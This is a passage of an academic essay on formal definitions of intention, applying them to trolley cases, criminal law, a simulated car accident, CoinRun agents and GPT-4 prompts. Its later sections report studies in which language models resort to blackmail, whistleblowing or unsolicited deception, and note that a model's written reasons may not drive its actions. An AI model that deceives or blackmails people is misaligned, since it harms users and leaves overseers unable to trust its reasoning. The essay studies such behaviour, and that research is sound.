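The outcome test grew out of a psychological model of how people infer an agent's intentions from its actions. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built this model using an *influence diagram*, a network with separate nodes for decisions, states of the world and sources of utility.

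To identify an agent's intention, they first find the *optimal policy*, the choice at each decision node that gives the highest expected utility. Any departure from the default choice slightly reduces utility. They then identify the best outcome the agent can foresee under that policy, which is the one with the largest product of utility and probability. Finally, they look for a smallest set of nodes in that outcome whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. Those nodes and their values are the intention.

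In the basic trolley case, saving the five has a utility of 5 and the death of the man on the side track has a utility of −1. The agent would leave the switch alone if the nodes for the five were removed, but would still throw it if the nodes for the one man were removed, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case, the model implies, as the 2018 definition does, that she intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

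A technical weakness of the second step is that adding the same constant to every utility can change which result the model selects, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose a policy leads to a result worth 10 with probability 0.2 and to a result worth 2 with probability 0.8. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives 2 and 1.6, so the model selects the first result. If we add 10 to every utility, the products become 4 and 9.6, and the model selects the second. The 2018 version avoids this by summing over all the settings the agent considers possible. It also fixes the values of variables instead of removing nodes, and lets the modeller restrict the alternatives.

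Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their account against published findings about the basic and loop cases and in their own large behavioural study. The study varied where people were on the tracks, how many there were and whether one of them was the agent's brother. When the agent diverted the trolley from one stranger towards two, participants rated the act highly impermissible and inferred that she intended to kill the two. When the one person on the main track was her brother, they rated the same act permissible and inferred that she was following a norm of valuing loved ones more and did not intend to kill the other two.

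A model that counts only lives cannot explain this difference. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues considered one in which the probability of judging the act permissible is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × d)),

where d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Since d is −1 in both cases, the formula gives 0.43 for both. They also considered a model based on the probability h that the agent intended harm:

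1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − h − 0.7))).

If an observer gives h a value of 0.9 for the agent who saves a stranger and 0.1 for the one who saves her brother, the formula gives 0.01 and 0.80. Their full model is a weighted average of the two, because the number of lives also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that the more people were on the main track, the more participants thought pulling the lever was permissible.

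These results support the idea that people consider utilities and intended outcomes when they judge whether an act is permissible. They provide almost no evidence about the action test, because the agents in these stories throw the switch deliberately, so participants never had to judge whether someone meant to throw it or fell against it.

In any case, the model could not have tested the comparison condition, because it assumes that the observed act was intended, which is what the action test is supposed to determine. To infer what the agent wants, the model draws possible desires and norms at random, calculates the best act for each combination, and keeps only the combinations whose best act matches what the agent did. It would therefore treat someone who tripped and threw the switch towards two strangers the same way it treats a deliberate killer.

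### Ward and colleagues' revision

Ward and colleagues find two faults in Definition 4.8. Under this definition, an agent can intend a result that it believes it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend a result that was plainly its reason for acting. Both faults occur in their example of a video recommendation algorithm that aims to maximize watch time. The algorithm can show a user something he likes, or something addictive that he will watch whatever his tastes. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest utility.

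A numerical example shows the faults. Suppose the user is asleep 20% of the time, whatever the algorithm shows him. The algorithm's utility is 2 if he is asleep, 1 if he is awake and watches, and 0 if he is awake and does not watch. Addictive content then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and dull content has 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If dull content were guaranteed to have the same results as addictive content, it would be just as good, so the algorithm intends to affect what the user does. The best value that it considers possible is "asleep". Definition 4.8 therefore implies that the algorithm shows addictive content with the intention that the user be asleep, and not with the intention that he watch.

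Ward and colleagues solve this by fixing an outcome only in some contexts. In the example, guaranteeing that the user watches when he is awake is enough, because dull content is then also worth 1.2. The guarantee is unnecessary when he is asleep, so the algorithm intends him to watch in the contexts where he is awake and intends nothing in the others.

Their definition concerns a *policy*, a rule that selects an act based on what the agent observes. Let π be the agent's policy and e a context. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables in O in context e if three conditions hold:

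- There is a set Y that includes all of O, and each variable in Y has its own set of contexts. For the variables in O, these contexts include e.
- For some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y, W). The right-hand side is the expected utility of π̂ when each variable in Y has the value it would have under π, but only in that variable's own contexts. W stands for all these sets of contexts together.
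- No smaller choice of variables or contexts would satisfy the inequality.

This revision still depends on the reference set. In Ward and colleagues' example, showing the user what he likes keeps him watching just as well as showing him addictive content, so the two policies tie. If the reference set includes the helpful policy, the inequality holds without fixing anything, so no non-empty set is minimal and the algorithm that shows addictive content intends nothing by it. The helpful policy has to be left out to conclude that the algorithm intends the user to watch. The revision also doesn't change the result for the student in the original model, because guaranteeing her grades is still enough without the job.

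Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. That model may be inaccurate, so the theorem is about what the agent believes it causes. They infer that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

The case of Jones and Smith is a counterexample to that inference. Jones poisons Smith while Black waits to make Jones shoot Smith if necessary. Suppose Jones is certain that Black would succeed. With the earlier numbers, poisoning is worth 9 to Jones and not poisoning is worth 7, because he would have to shoot. Guaranteeing only Smith's death leaves not poisoning at 7, because Smith would die anyway. Guaranteeing only that Jones fires no shot reduces it to 0, because Smith then lives. Guaranteeing both raises it to 10, which is more than poisoning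 is worth. The two variables therefore form a minimal set, and Jones intentionally causes Smith's death even though it would have happened anyway.

The theorem still holds in this case because the poisoning is an actual cause of the death. The mistake is to assume that a cause must change the outcome even when nothing else is held fixed.

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the woman who saves Tom and Jim intentionally causes both men's survival under this definition too, so its result still differs from that of the action test. Ward and colleagues never claim that the definition and the test should agree, since they distinguish their subject from intentional action.

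### What the law requires

Ashton derives twelve requirements for a definition of intent from criminal law. Two closely match parts of the action test, namely that the agent was free to choose another action and that it performed an action. Others concern the agent's own view of what its acts will cause, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent by the epistemic state. None of the twelve resembles the comparison condition. In law, a person can intend a result without having chosen the best available act by her own standards.

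One requirement, taken from law, is that anything a person must bring about to achieve an intended result also counts as directly intended. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, even though his goal was to expose corruption. The outcome test can give the same answer, because the man would have no reason to offer a bribe if the mayor were certain to take one anyway and the exposure would follow.

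The law and the outcome test can give different results for foreseen side effects. Suppose someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will almost certainly kill the passengers. He doesn't want them to die, and he would plant the bomb even if it made no difference to whether they died, so by the outcome test he does not intend their deaths. Lawyers call his state of mind *oblique intent*, and in England it can be enough for murder. The standard direction to juries requires that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty and that the defendant knew this. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition excludes oblique intent, because it covers only results that the agent wants.

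The action test can include such side effects if the modeller describes the act broadly. If A = 1 means "destroys the aircraft and kills the passengers", and the bomber thinks this is better for him than leaving the aircraft alone, he intended to do it. Under a similarly broad description, the agent at the trolley lever intended to kill the man on the side track. For the bomber this matches the legal result, but only because the modeller chose to count the deaths as part of the act.

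Ashton also gives his own definition of direct intent. The agent must have had alternatives, been able to observe or infer the result, and foreseen that the act could cause it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, but the definition accepts the availability of an act less likely to cause it as evidence of an *implicit aim*. Ashton defends this on the grounds that courts cannot directly observe what a defendant was thinking. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny that he aimed to harm him.

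Taken literally, however, this clause also covers the trolley case. Pulling the lever was more likely to kill the man on the side track than standing by, so by this clause the agent directly intended his death. An implicit aim requires only that the act made the result more likely than some alternative would have, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness starts from the same comparison. The clause therefore blurs the distinction between aims and side effects that the outcome test was designed to draw.

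The law also more readily counts unlikely outcomes as intended. In an example Ashton takes from the legal literature, an assassin kills his target with a shot from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. Legally, he directly intended the death, since otherwise people could attempt unlikely crimes with impunity. He also intended it under Definition 4.8 if the death is what makes the shot worth taking, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner might prefer to say that he hoped for it.

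By Ashton's requirements, the woman at the river directly intends to save Tom and Jim, because she could have acted otherwise, she foresaw that she could save them, and their survival was her aim. This is true even though saving George would have been worth half a unit more to her.

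## Testing a system whose beliefs and goals are unknown

The woman at the river has exact utilities because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote them into the example. They concede that real agents do not come with complete probabilities and utilities. We can at least ask a person what she believed and wanted. In some older AI programs, the programmers wrote the system's beliefs, desires and intentions into the code, where anyone could read them.

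Many modern systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, often a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. None of these values is labelled as the probability of a causal setting or the utility of a world, so we cannot compute the sum in the comparison condition.

A system can learn to pursue something other than what earned it rewards, so the training reward may be the wrong utility function to use. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that best explains the system's behaviour, assuming that the system maximises one. Because this method infers utilities from acts, almost any act can then pass the comparison condition.

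Two other methods do not use the system's utility function. One is to assume that the system has a particular goal and measure how well its policy serves that goal. The other is to change the system's surroundings and check whether its policy changes.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues developed the first method in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The investigator picks an event, such as a collision, and a set of allowed policies. A program then calculates three probabilities of reaching the event from a given state:

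- P_max, the highest probability that any allowed policy achieves
- P_min, the lowest
- P_π, the probability under the system's own policy π.

The *scope of agency* is P_max − P_min, or how much difference the choice of policy can make. The *intention quotient* is the position of the system's policy within that range:

(P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the maximum is 0.9, the minimum 0.1 and the system's own probability 0.7, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

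For a sequence of states, the method averages the quotients, weighting each by its state's scope. Suppose the next state has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.1. The combined quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.68. The second state lowers the result only slightly because the system could do little in it.

The scope resembles the choice condition, but it measures influence over a result rather than the number of options. The prisoner with two buttons that open the same trapdoor has a scope of 0 for the trapdoor's opening, however the modeller divides up the prisoner's actions. The quotient is then 0 divided by 0, so there is no verdict.

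The quotient corresponds to the comparison condition for a hypothetical agent that cares only about the event. If the agent assigns utility 1 to reaching the event and 0 to missing it, a policy's expected utility is its probability of reaching the event. Provided the scope is above 0, a policy is at least as good as every allowed alternative exactly when its quotient is 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also accept lower quotients as evidence, since a system may pursue a goal imperfectly.

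This tolerance depends on which policies the investigator allows. In the first example, excluding every policy with a probability below 0.5 raises the minimum to 0.5 and lowers the scope to 0.4 and the quotient to 0.5, although the system behaves as before.

The match with the action test also fails because the quotient concerns whether the agent was aiming at an event, while the action test concerns whether he performed an act on purpose. The quotient doesn't separate aims from side effects either. Suppose the trolley lever is certain to work and the agent's policy is to pull it. The man on the side track dies with probability 1 under that policy and 0 under the alternative, so both the scope and the quotient for his death are 1. They are also 1 for the survival of the five. The method therefore gives equally strong evidence that the agent was aiming at each result, whereas under the outcome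 test he intended only to save the five.

### A car that hits a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident. A parked truck blocks the view of a car approaching a crossing on a slippery road, and the car hits a pedestrian. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second, while the pedestrian moves at random but tends to use the crossing and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. The allowed policies exclude any that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

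The test allows a conclusion only if the scope is at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

For the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18. The car had behaved much like one trying to hit the pedestrian, but on that road almost any policy would have carried a similar risk. The program therefore generated variations of the accident in batches of five, changing how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour.

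The same procedure separated three driving policies:

| Driver | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Evidence of intentional behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | yes |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against |

The descriptions of the drivers come from *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis. He wrote the first driver's policy and the accident by hand to illustrate the method, and he calls the thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The results match how he designed the drivers, which is encouraging, but they don't test the method on a system whose aims were unknown. He notes that a fuller validation would compare the method's results with people's judgements.

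A smaller doubt concerns the collision formula. As printed in both the paper and the thesis, it counts a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, so a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead in the same lane would count as hit. The "or" is presumably a mistake for "and", but the reported numbers depend on which version the program used.

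### Commitment, negligence and a misread speed sign

The thesis extends the method from single accidents to any set of states, such as all those close to a collision. It also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so the cautious driver's quotient is 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.86 for avoiding him.

A new definition of commitment follows the idea behind Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. A system is committed to an event if, from some point in the sequence onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible and not yet almost certain. Taken literally, though, any sequence that ends in the event meets this definition, because we can choose the last state as the starting point. The event has already happened by then, so the definition doesn't restrict the quotient. Even the cautious driver would count as committed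 to a collision it failed to avoid. The definition needs to require a starting point early enough that the system can still affect the outcome.

All the probabilities come from the investigator's model of the environment, not from the system's beliefs. Cano Córdoba describes a self-driving car whose faulty camera software confuses 30 and 80 on speed signs. In a 30 km/h zone the car accelerates to 80, and the method yields evidence that it speeds intentionally, although it is only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows. Ruth made the same kind of error when she mistook arsenic for sugar. If the action test used the car's own beliefs, it could count driving at 80 as intended and breaking the limit as unintended.

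He defends the method by arguing that the flaw is systematic, so for other road users the car is no different from one that speeds on purpose. This similarity doesn't show what the car was aiming at, though it may justify holding the manufacturer responsible.

He also suggests that a middling quotient can indicate negligence or recklessness, as with the driver that ignores the pedestrian. But a system that wants both to hit the pedestrian and to reach the end of the street quickly might compromise and get the same quotient. The thesis lists such trade-offs among the reasons an intentional system may fall short of the maximum.

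### Fixing an outcome and watching the policy

Ward and colleagues' belief-based definition of intentionally causing an outcome compares expected utilities after fixing that outcome. Their *behavioural* definition avoids assuming a goal. It fixes the outcome in the real environment instead and checks whether the system changes its policy.

Let M be a model of the environment and Γ(M) the policy that the system adopts in it. As before, Y is a set of variables and W gives the contexts in which each variable is fixed at the value it has under the system's original policy, π. The system behaviourally intends an outcome in context e if the outcome's variable belongs to some Y, with e among its contexts, such that

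Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W),

and no smaller choice of variables or contexts would do. No utility function appears in the formula.

The two definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility after every intervention. Fixing Y at the values that π produces leaves the expected utility of π unchanged. If the system nevertheless switches to another policy, that policy must now be at least as good as π, as the belief-based definition requires.

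The second assumption deals with ties. In the trolley case where the lever takes no effort to pull and the side track is empty, pulling and not pulling are equally good once the five are certain to live. An optimal agent might still pull, and he would then seem not to have intended to save them. Ward and colleagues therefore assume that the system chooses π over the alternative only if π is strictly better.

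The investigator's causal model must also match the system's own. Ward and colleagues recognise that without these assumptions the definition applies very widely. A thermostat that turns on the heating would stop doing so if something else kept the room warm, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. They think the definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent.

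### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with CoinRun, a game in which a player runs through an obstacle course to collect a coin, normally at the far right end. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a system on such levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The system ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Since making the coin available did not change the system's policy, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. A second system, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

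This result is useful because the two systems behave alike on an ordinary level. It also shows why the training reward is a poor substitute for a utility function, since the first system had learned to reach the end of the level instead of pursuing the coin.

The other demonstrations use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and fix outcomes by adding words to the prompt. In one, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 tells him to chew the aspirin unless he is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

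In another example, the prompt instructs GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentions a banana first, GPT-4 stops hinting, but if the user mentions an apple, it keeps hinting. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

In the most awkward case, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to make it. Saying that he already has this knowledge changes the response, so a simple application of the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

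Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4, just as the nephew did not recognise his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, the result may have been intentional.

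Under both readings, GPT-4 refused because the user mentioned C-4, not because he already had the knowledge. If an agent's only aim were to inform him, his already having the knowledge would remove its reason to translate but give it no reason to refuse. The added sentence both mentioned C-4 and indicated that the user had the knowledge, so the refusal is weak evidence of intention even if the second reading is right. One could test this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 without indicating what the user knows.

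### Sentences that change more than the outcome

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined related questions rather than repeated these demonstrations, but they show that such a test needs care. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about its next move in a grid and inserted a sentence. One kind of inserted sentence said that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The main analysis covered 201 cases in which this was not the move the model eventually made. The sentence always switched the model's preference when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more.

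These sentences only told the model what to do, without fixing any outcome, and it usually complied. Even a neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A single changed answer, like those in the GPT-4 demonstrations, could therefore be due to the wording alone. A better test would repeat each prompt many times and compare the results with those from adding neutral text of similar length.

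*Thought Branches* (2025) found much smaller effects from handwritten insertions in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Timing may explain the difference. In the grid experiment, the model had to move immediately after the inserted sentence, whereas in the blackmail scenarios the model kept reasoning and often ignored or overwrote the insertion. Replacing a sentence with alternatives the model produced at that point had larger effects, cutting the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

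Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did, so a reason that a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour. This weakens another of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations, in which GPT-4 learns that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 writes that it must first get the user to say "monkey", and then tries to. Its hints change once the user has said the word, and that change is better evidence of what it intends than the written plan.

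Another design removes the system's influence instead of guaranteeing a result. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) changed the order of turns in a game so that a model's message could no longer affect the other player's decision. A rational agent would have less reason to deceive in this version. In Cano Córdoba's terms, the message has a scope of 0 for that decision. This design doesn't require telling the model that the desired result has already occurred, but the model still has to understand the new rules.

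*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a language model's beliefs may be harder to identify than a person's or an animal's. The model's beliefs change easily with context, and it may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An investigator who adds a sentence to fix an outcome may therefore also change the beliefs being studied.

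The goal the test finds may not be the model's own. In the banana case, it came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that none of the experimental designs it tried could show that a deceptive objective belonged to the model. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to establish that a model has its own aims. It matters less for the action test, which does not depend on where an agent's utilities came from. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to the airport drives there intentionally, even though the passenger chose the destination.

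### Agents without a model of the world

Some reinforcement learning systems use a model of their environment to predict the effects of their actions. *Model-free* systems, which don't use one, strengthen whatever behavior has earned rewards in the past, and after training they look up an action for the current state. An epistemic state consists partly of causal models, so it is hard to see how a model-free system could have one.

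Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free reinforcement learning agent can intend things. They compare it to a person acting quickly from habit, since people often act intentionally without deliberating. They then apply the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In their view, having a reward function can count as wanting the result. Training made the agent more likely to choose actions that led to the rewarded result more often than the alternatives did, and they suggest that this training history can stand in for the belief and its influence on the act.

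They admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the system cannot predict the results of its actions. They conclude, more cautiously, that a model-free system can be called intentional only when it is considered together with its training environment. A possible objection comes from the legal defence of automatism, which is available to someone who does something while asleep that would otherwise be a crime.

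The action test gives their view some support, because it requires only that suitable probabilities and utilities exist for us to use. The agent does not have to calculate expected utilities itself. Some model-free systems also store an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. We could compare those estimates directly, without knowing which causal settings underlie them. If the estimate is 6 for turning right and 4 for turning left, a system that turns right passes the comparison condition.

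The outcome test is harder to apply because it requires knowing what each action would be worth if some result were guaranteed, which a list of estimates doesn't include. The training environment can provide a causal model, but it may not show what the system was aiming at. The first CoinRun system earned its rewards by getting coins, so on Ashton and Franklin's account one could say that it wanted them. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test implies that getting the coin was not its reason for running right. When the two disagree, the behavioural result is more informative, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

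### Random moves during training

A system that always chose the action it estimated to be best might never discover that another action was better. Many training methods therefore make the system choose at random some of the time, for instance on one move in ten.

Suppose the system with estimates of 6 for right and 4 for left moves at random and turns left. It turned left and had two feasible actions, but 4 is less than 6, so by the action test it did not intend to turn left. If it had randomly turned right, all three conditions would have held and the test would have counted the move as intended. Yet the estimates would have played no part in either move. As with the man who trips and falls against the trolley lever, the test counts a move as intended because it happens to suit the agent.

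One might reply that exploring is worthwhile, so the estimate of 4 understates the value of turning left. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a single try would reveal left to be worth 8 on each of the next 100 moves. Trying it costs 2 now and gains an average of

0.1 × 100 × (8 − 6) = 20

later, so turning left is better by 18. A system that turned left for this reason would pass the comparison condition, and we would naturally say that it explored on purpose, like someone trying a new restaurant. But a system that only follows a random draw makes no such estimate. The reasoning belongs to the programmer who included random moves in the training method.

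The payoff check that follows from Quillien and German's definition gives the same result for both random moves. If we raise the estimate for left to 8 or lower the estimate for right to 2, the random draw still selects the same action, so neither move depends on the estimated payoffs. The system's ordinary moves do depend on them, because it would start turning left as soon as left had the higher estimate.
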